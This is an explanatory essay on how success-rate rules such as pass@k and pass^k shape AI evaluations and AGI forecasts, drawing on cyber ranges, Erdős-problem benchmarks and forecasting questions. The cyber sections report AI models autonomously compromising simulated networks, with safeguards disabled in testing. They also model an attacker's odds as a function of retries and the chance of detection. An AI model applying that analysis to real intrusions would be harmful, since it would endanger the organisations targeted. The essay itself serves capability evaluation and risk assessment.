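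The interval for 6 of 10 is 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the interval for 3 of 10. Between them, the two versions of Mythos Preview finished nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three completions about 37% of the time. Better evidence of progress comes from Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had finished before. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

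In a task with 32 steps, a small improvement on each step can also double the number of completions. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes 30% of the time would succeed at 96.3% of steps. To finish 60% of the time, it would need 98.4%.

### What a row of failures leaves open

If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail every attempt about 5% of the time. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of attempts:

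| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a large number of attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that a success rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 failures in a row, and no number of failures can show that the rate is zero.

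These limits also apply only to the conditions of the test. Models were still completing more steps of The Last Ones as they approached the cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget to help further. A model might also do better with different agent software.

Partial progress can give some warning of what a model might soon do. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, the same result as a model that gets stuck on the first step every time, but it completed 16 steps on average, so it was much closer to finishing.

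Some behaviours are dangerous even when they are very rare, and a test of ordinary size is unlikely to find any example of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way. This probability is tiny for most prompts but much higher for a few, and the highest value rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. They extend this trend to forecast the highest probability among the far larger number of prompts that users will send. In their experiments, these forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts.

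Their approach differs from pass@k, which repeats the same task. Users send many different prompts, so the overall risk may come mostly from a few prompts on which the model is unusually likely to fail. The method would be hard to apply to a network attack, since each attempt can take 100 million tokens and few organisations could afford thousands of attempts.

### An attacker can try again

AI developers and governments set danger thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Pass@k is a natural rule for deciding whether a model has reached one, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones were 30%, nine attempts would give an attacker a 96% chance of at least one completion. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 44 attempts at the lower end of the confidence interval and three at the upper end. That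 difference may greatly affect the cost of an attack, but it matters little to whether the attack is possible at all.

However, real attackers can't always retry freely. Each attempt costs money, so the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A failed attempt may also alert the victim, who can then fix the weakness. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of being noticed and ending the attack for good. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

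- p / (p + d(1 − p))

If the victim never notices a failure, d is 0 and the attacker always succeeds eventually, as under pass@k with unlimited attempts. If the victim notices every failure, d is 1 and the attacker's chance of success is p, the single-attempt success rate. When p is 30%, the attacker would eventually succeed 81% of the time if the victim noticed one failure in ten, and 46% of the time if the victim noticed half of them.

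The Last Ones can't show how high d would be in practice, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have triggered a security alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

An attacker who is noticed and shut out of one company can also move on to another, and one success among hundreds of companies may be enough. Pass@k therefore remains the better guide for a government that wants to know whether anyone will be harmed, even if every company notices every failed attempt. A single company that wants to know its own risk needs something closer to pass@1.

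### The institute's measure at 80% reliability

AISI uses a much stricter rule to measure how fast cyber abilities are improving. Like METR, it calculates time horizons, but it focuses on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The tasks are narrower than The Last Ones and test one skill at a time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

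In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an estimate of eight months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts between eight and 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The tasks were therefore too easy to measure either model's horizon accurately.

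AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones. The low limit keeps results comparable over time and prevents the best models from solving nearly everything, but it also means the results understate what those models can do.

The newer Mythos Preview was almost perfect on single-skill tasks of up to 12 hours but finished the 20-hour network attack only 60% of the time. It would count as able to carry out that attack under pass@10, but not under a rule that requires 80% success, based on its measured rate. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a true rate above 80%.

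AISI describes its scores for narrow tasks as average success rates over a set of attempts, often five. Readers could mistake these scores for pass@5.

### Success in every completed run

By the end of 2026, two models had met a far stricter standard on a harder network, Zero Energy, which AISI built with stronger security and without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated technical problem.

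These results satisfy all the counting rules, including pass^k. Even so, the true success rate could be as low as 78% after 12 successes in a row, and as low as 76% after 11. All 23 runs also used the same network, so they show that the models can repeat this attack but not that they would succeed as often elsewhere. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

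The test was also easier than a real attack. OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

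The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. Paying for failed attempts at these prices would hardly discourage a well-funded attacker, so the chance of being noticed matters more.

### Sixty-eight open conjectures

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still unsolved. AI systems had solved some by the summer of 2026, but it was hard to tell how often they failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also often didn't report how many attempts they had made, what the attempts had cost or how much mathematicians had helped.

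Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, therefore created a benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and each had to be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems because two problems are split into several parts.

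To solve a conjecture, a model has to prove or disprove it in the formal proof language Lean. The model works without human help or internet access, though it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

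Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets or different agent settings. Counting all attempts, the model solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
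| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, the oldest of these, dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Continuing that set to n numbers makes the largest one 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

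### What one proof settles

The proof for problem 571 is no less certain than the results for problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time, because the two failed attempts at 571 don't affect whether the proof is valid. Lean also checks every step, which nearly eliminates the false positives that limit repeated sampling in programming.

A small risk of error remains. Lean probably has bugs, although Epoch AI expects them to cause false positives only very rarely (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A conjecture could also be mistranslated into Lean, and a model might then prove something other than what Erdős asked. Contributors to a public library had already translated 50 of the conjectures. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Neither risk depends on how often the model failed before it succeeded.

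One valid proof is enough to show that problem 571 is solved, but the number of failures matters for claims about what GPT-6 Astra can do. Whether it can solve problem 571 is harder to judge, because one success in three attempts is compatible with success rates from about 1% to 91%. Judging whether it can solve important open problems in general requires the full list of problems it tried, including those it never solved.

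For 56 of the 63 conjectures that remained unsolved, Epoch completed two to five attempts each. All 172 attempts failed, which suggests an average success rate below about 2%. But three failures on a single conjecture are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so the model may have a good chance of solving some of these conjectures.

A failure may also be weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability, because the model has to write its argument in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain.

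Repeated successes still have some value, since a second proof may use a different idea. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem essentially the same.

### Why the score depends on the budget

GPT-6 Astra solved three conjectures in the official run, including problem 1, a 95-year-old conjecture that it disproved. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch calculated its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The true prices were about twice as high, so the failed attempts had cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by counting only solutions that cost no more than $300. The solution to problem 1 had cost $405, so it did not count towards the score.

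The same run would have given different scores under other limits:

| Limit per conjecture | Conjectures solved in the official run |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 of 68 |
| $300 | 2 of 68 |
| $500 | 3 of 68 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the model could see how much money it supposedly had left and may have planned its work accordingly.

A larger budget per attempt seems to have mattered more than extra attempts. All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while all four successes on the other three problems cost more. The records don't show that repeated $300 attempts would have solved a third problem. Pass@k for this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without the budget per attempt. Five $300 attempts cost as much as one $1,500 attempt, but only the $1,500 attempt could have found the disproof of problem 1, which cost $1,384.

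The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each conjecture solved. All attempts together cost more than $220,000. If that total includes the official run, the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, although some of the money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again.

Other people have since solved more of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The solved share therefore depends on whose attempts count:

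| Attempts counted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt, $300 limit | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch's attempts reported in September | 5 of 68 | 7% |
| Anyone, with or without AI, at any cost | 17 of 68 | 25% |

The last row shows how much of the list has been settled by mathematicians and AI systems combined. It doesn't give the success rate of any AI system, because outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or what they cost. Only the first row allows a fair comparison between models.

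Even a low share of solved problems is hard to compare with results from other collections. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, or 2.5%. That is close to GPT-6 Astra's 3%, but nobody had selected those statements for difficulty or importance. The nine statements came from only seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom judged only four of those to be unambiguously solved.

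### Pooling attempts on FrontierMath

Epoch had already studied results from many attempts and from pooled models on its older FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems have known answers. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so many blind guesses would still score close to zero, unlike on the AIME.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three difficulty tiers:

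| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the score by less than the one before, and Epoch estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

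This still doesn't prove that GPT-5 could never solve them. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so it would need roughly 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. The ten problems had 132 attempts each, and the model would fail that many in a row about 88% of the time. Epoch would still describe such a problem as "within reach".

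Epoch also combined these runs with 95 others by various models, and together they solved 57% of the problems at least once. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system in the pool solved, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. GPT-5's 32 runs added just one problem that none of the others had solved.

The 57% is a pass@k score for a whole collection of systems, so a user without an answer key could not have reached it on new problems of the same kind.

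Pass@k and pass^k can differ noticeably after only two attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier in each of two runs. It solved eight at least once, for a pass@2 of 17%, so it must have solved four both times, for a pass^2 of 8%. The two runs used different software, so some of the variation may not be due to chance.

Epoch suggested that problems a model solves once may be the ones its successors will solve reliably, which would make pass@k an early sign of progress. It estimated that even unlimited attempts by all the models in its 2025 pool would solve less than 70% of the problems in the first three tiers. In 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on those tiers. Epoch had corrected the problem set by then, so the figures are not directly comparable. If the problems had stayed the same, though,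 at least 30 percentage points of that score would have come from problems that no model in the 2025 pool had solved in any run.

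## Definitions of AGI in forecasting questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the best-known milestone in AI forecasting, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. That description is too vague to settle a prediction, so forecasting questions replace it with specific tests. Each test needs a rule for how many attempts must succeed, which some questions state and others leave to whoever judges the outcome. Metaculus's main AGI question uses different rules for different parts of its definition.

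### The Metaculus question on general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020. On 26 October 2026, its median forecast was 8 November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters, with a 50% chance of a date between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been February 2033 in June, so it moved more than two years earlier in four months.

To settle the question, four conditions have to be met by one "unified" system, meaning one that isn't a bundle of separate specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its answers to exam questions or report on its progress while building something.

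One condition in Metaculus's AGI question is that the system be "able to reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges talk to an AI and to people and try to tell which is which. The questions are difficult, and participants can exchange text, images and audio. However, "a single demonstration" is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed, according to a March 2026 copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

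These words can be reconciled if "reliably" describes the ability and the demonstration is the evidence for it, but one success is very weak evidence of reliability. A system that passes 5% of its tests has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. The rules don't require developers to report the failures, so in practice the criterion is pass@k with no limit on k.

To meet the robotics condition, a robot with written instructions must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, without human control. Again, "a single demonstration" is enough.

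One success is stronger evidence here, because a long assembly leaves many chances to fail. Suppose assembling the model car takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish only 0.7% of its cars, using about 150 kits per success, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish 61%. Both robots could satisfy the condition, and a video of one finished car would not show which robot built it.

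For general knowledge, the system needs "at least 90% mean accuracy" on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. If every subject has equal weight, a system could guess blindly in six subjects, score 99% in the other 51 and still pass with an average of 91%. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that also requires at least 75% in every subject, which would exclude this system. Longterm Wiki's copy doesn't include that requirement.

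The knowledge condition also doesn't specify how many answers the system may generate for each question. A majority vote would probably count, as it did in the MATH forecasts.

### One program per problem, and every test passed

The programming condition is much more precise. Manifold states it as "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0%" on the interview-level problems in APPS, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues also used to test Codex.

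*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) defines strict accuracy as the share of problems for which the program passes every test, and a more lenient score as the average share of tests passed. If a model wrote one program per problem and each passed nine of its ten tests, the lenient score would be 90% and the strict accuracy zero. The lenient score was useful when models could rarely write a fully correct program, because it could show improvements that strict accuracy missed.

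"Strict" describes how one program is scored on its tests, while "top-1" means that the model gets only one program per problem. The question excludes scores for which a model generates k outputs and "the best output is selected". The rule is therefore pass@1, not pass^k, so a model that solves each problem in nine out of ten attempts would qualify.

The wording is less clear about systems that generate many programs and choose one without the answer key, as Chen and colleagues did when they filtered Codex programs using the examples in each APPS problem. A literal reading excludes this method too. But a product that filters programs internally still gives its user one program per request, and a judge might accept that as top-1.

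### Different results from the same record

A system with the same success rate on every task could meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose it succeeds in exactly one of 20 attempts at each task. It passes one Turing test, builds one car and writes one correct program for each programming problem. It therefore meets the Turing-test and robotics conditions, but its top-1 accuracy on the programming problems is 5%, below the required 90%. If the question had allowed the best of 20 programs for each problem, the system would have scored 100%.

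This inconsistency matters most for the condition AI meets last, because a system has to satisfy all four. That condition is probably building the model car, the only one that requires a physical robot. If so, the date the question resolves depends on one of its two most lenient rules. Requiring a system to build four cars out of five would delay that date, while a stricter programming rule might not change it.

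The question also allows three ways to establish that a system has met all four conditions: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The developers' statement could settle the question without anyone outside the company seeing how many attempts had failed.

Some forecasters doubt that Metaculus' strong AGI question describes AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small prediction market on whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. In April 2026, the market gave a 76% chance that the question was too weak. The creator's example of a possible weakness was a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself, rather than a system that succeeds only occasionally.

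### Questions that state the rule

Other questions leave less room for interpretation. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) asks about coding problems that an AI solves "on its first try", which is pass@1 with a threshold of 80%. AlphaCode's results with ten submissions per problem would not count, however many problems it solved. However, "first try", like "top-1", doesn't specify whether attempts hidden inside a product count. In March 2025, the median forecast was 2027.

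ARC Prize allows two answers per puzzle, so its scores are a form of pass@2. The limit doesn't apply to the attempts a system makes to produce those answers, and the preview version of o3 made as many as 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

A forecasting question based on such a leaderboard adopts the leaderboard's scoring rule, often without mentioning it. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) asked for the winning score in that year's ARC Prize competition. The correct range was 20% to 30%, which forecasters had given a 54% chance. If the winning system submitted its more likely answer first, the second answer allowed per puzzle could at most have doubled its score. With only one answer per puzzle, it might have scored as little as 10% to 15%, a range that forecasters considered very unlikely.

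The comparison with people uses yet another rule. Good Judgment Open quotes ARC Prize as saying that "Humans have collectively scored 100% in ARC." A collective score pools many people's successes, much as Epoch AI pooled different models' successes on FrontierMath, so one person allowed two answers per puzzle might not solve every puzzle.

### Eight-hour tasks at 80% success

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey question that specified a success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answers were 2030 for AI experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 2037 for the general public.

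Like METR's horizons, the milestone is an average over single attempts at many tasks, so it doesn't guarantee reliability on any particular one.

Using an 80% rule instead of a 50% rule changes the date by years. Under a 50% rule, AI would probably have reached the eight-hour mark before the survey began, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate is very uncertain.

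Forecasters may also have underestimated growth in the 80% horizon. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours about five to ten months later, well before 2028. But the fast progress of those few months may not continue.

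### Definitions that leave the success rate open

The same survey's definition of AGI is less clear about reliability. An AI system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The first figure is the human's skill level and the second is the share of tasks, so there is no required success rate for each task. An AI that did better than the professional on most attempts but occasionally made a disastrous mistake might or might not qualify.

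The definition limits the number of attempts indirectly, because the AI can cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. If one attempt costs a tenth of what the human would earn, the AI could make 50 attempts within that limit. Those attempts would help only if the AI could recognise a good result, and any human time spent checking would make the comparison less favourable to the AI.

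The institute asked for the year in which most panel members would agree that such a system exists, assuming they did so before 2100. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are much later than the Metaculus forecast, but the definitions differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the counting rule.

A large 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts shows how strongly wording can affect forecasts. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 1,714 respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the survey asked about the full automation of all occupations, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

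Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do all tasks should also be able to do all occupations. One possible explanation for the gap between the two forecasts is that respondents took "all tasks" to require one successful demonstration of each task, and an occupation to require doing its tasks correctly every working day, though the figures can't show whether they did. Neither phrase specifies a success rate, so two researchers who expect the same progress could give different dates.

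### The automated coder

Forecasters at AI Futures, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, have recognised this kind of disagreement. One of the group's milestones is the automated coder, an AI that can take over the coding work at an AI company. In a comment on the group's blog, one forecaster, apparently Eli Lifland, explained why his expected date for it differed from that of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo.

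This was partly because Kokotajlo thought a "lower reliability/success rate is required" and that the coding tasks an AI would have to automate take people less time. He also expected slightly faster progress, with METR's horizon doubling every 4 months, while his colleague expected it to double every 4.5 months.

Disagreement about reliability can matter more than this small difference in pace. If the failure rate is constant, as Ord assumes, and horizons double every four months, requiring 99% success instead of 80% on tasks of the same length would delay the milestone by about 18 months. The comment includes no such figures, so the effect on the two forecasts may be smaller.

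A forecast about AI coding at a company can reasonably leave the required success rate open, because that rate depends on how easily the company can detect mistakes. Automated tests might make an 80% success rate good enough for some work, while a hidden error in a long training run could waste weeks. But a forecast that doesn't state a required rate is hard to check afterwards.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

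In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as adding that "a legitimate AI researcher" might follow by March 2028.

Later descriptions of the intern differ in how much help it may receive. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* summarises Will Douglas Heaven's interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and describes a system that can "independently tackle tasks requiring a few days of human effort". When OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal, it defined the intern as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days.

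The phrase "can carry out" leaves open how often the system must succeed. Under the most lenient reading, completing one task that takes a few days would be enough, even if the system had failed many others. OpenAI based its announcement on its own measurements (Fortune, 2026), but it did not include a minimum success rate in the definition.

OpenAI's published results would not satisfy a strict rule. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The highest success rate OpenAI has reported for tasks of that length is 35%. If more than half of those successes also involved an intervention, agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks on their own.

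These results don't necessarily contradict the announcement. The definition allows human direction, and a human intern also needs help. The success rates include some work that may not have been well defined, and they cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier could determine. The rate might be higher on clearly specified research tasks. But if "independently" means that the system must usually finish without help, nothing OpenAI published shows that it had reached the goal by September.

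OpenAI's next goal, an automated researcher planned for 2028, has the same problem. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments "with less human input or supervision". Unless OpenAI specifies how much less, and how often the experiments must succeed, people could disagree about whether it met the deadline.

### How another reading would change the date

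The table compares the main definitions. Where the wording gives no success rate, the third column says so.

| Milestone | Deciding words | Implied rule | Would another reading change the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Turing test | "a single demonstration" | One success, with no limit on attempts | Possibly later if "reliably" required repeated passes |
| Metaculus, model car | "a single demonstration" | One success, with no limit on attempts | Probably later under a stricter rule, since this may be the last condition AI meets |
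| Metaculus, general knowledge | "90% mean accuracy" | Average score, number of attempts open | Probably not, if the model car comes last |
| Manifold's copy, programming | "top-1 strict accuracy" | pass@1 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Metaculus, competition coding | "on its first try" | pass@1 of more than 80% | Earlier if several submissions counted |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour tasks | "80% success" | Average over single attempts | Yes: a 50% rule would probably give early 2026 |
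| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | "outperform" | No success rate, but a limit on cost | Later if the AI had to do better nearly every time |
| AI Impacts, machine intelligence | "all tasks" | No success rate | Later if one success per task were not enough |
| AI Futures, automated coder | "reliability/success rate" | Each forecaster chooses a level | Yes: this partly explains two forecasters' different dates |
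| OpenAI, research intern | "under human direction" | No success rate, help allowed | Probably later than September 2026 if it had to work unaided |

A stricter rule about how many attempts must succeed can delay the date at which an AI milestone counts as reached, but can never make it earlier. The delay is short if a single new model raises the success rate from almost zero to almost 100%, and long if reliability improves slowly after the first success.

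### Disputes after the event

Even a clear rule about the score can leave open which attempts count. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had a deadline of the end of 2025. One trader argued that a new model that later took the most recent exam should count if it had not seen the questions. He accepted that the market should not yet resolve if its "before the IMO" clauses applied strictly.

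His reading would allow many more attempts. At the live competition, a company's system has to deliver one set of solutions by a deadline. If later runs count, many companies can try the same exam with many models, and a single gold-medal result is enough. Banning models that have seen the questions prevents one unfair advantage but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and forecaster, ran into a similar problem when she scored her predictions for 2026. In January, she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

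One of Cotra's two predictions about games was that AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. She considered this settled after Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June. She cited one finished game by each model rather than a success rate, which seems reasonable for a game in which a player can recover from mistakes. She also compared Fable's playing time of about 50 hours with a child's.

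The other prediction required a "win rate" in the card game Slay the Spire 2 comparable to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI agents had won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Cotra could have counted the prediction as fulfilled if it had required only one win. She did not count it, partly because the agents used software built specially for the game, which she had excluded.

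Reliability also mattered for a prediction that a single success would have settled. Cotra thought AI was clearly not yet able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and expected poor reliability and judgment to be serious obstacles. To plan even one such wedding, an agent would have to handle the venue, caterers, guests and seating without a serious mistake.

The prediction about organising a children's birthday party was harder to score. Two AI models helped Cotra review her predictions. Claude Fable's answer was that an AI had probably already done it without anyone documenting it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was that it probably had not happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but called the result unclear. When one success anywhere is enough, a single documented party would prove that AI can do it, but failing to find one doesn't rule out an undocumented success. Predicting that an agent would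 succeed in organising at least eight of ten test parties would have avoided this problem, though someone would have had to run the test.
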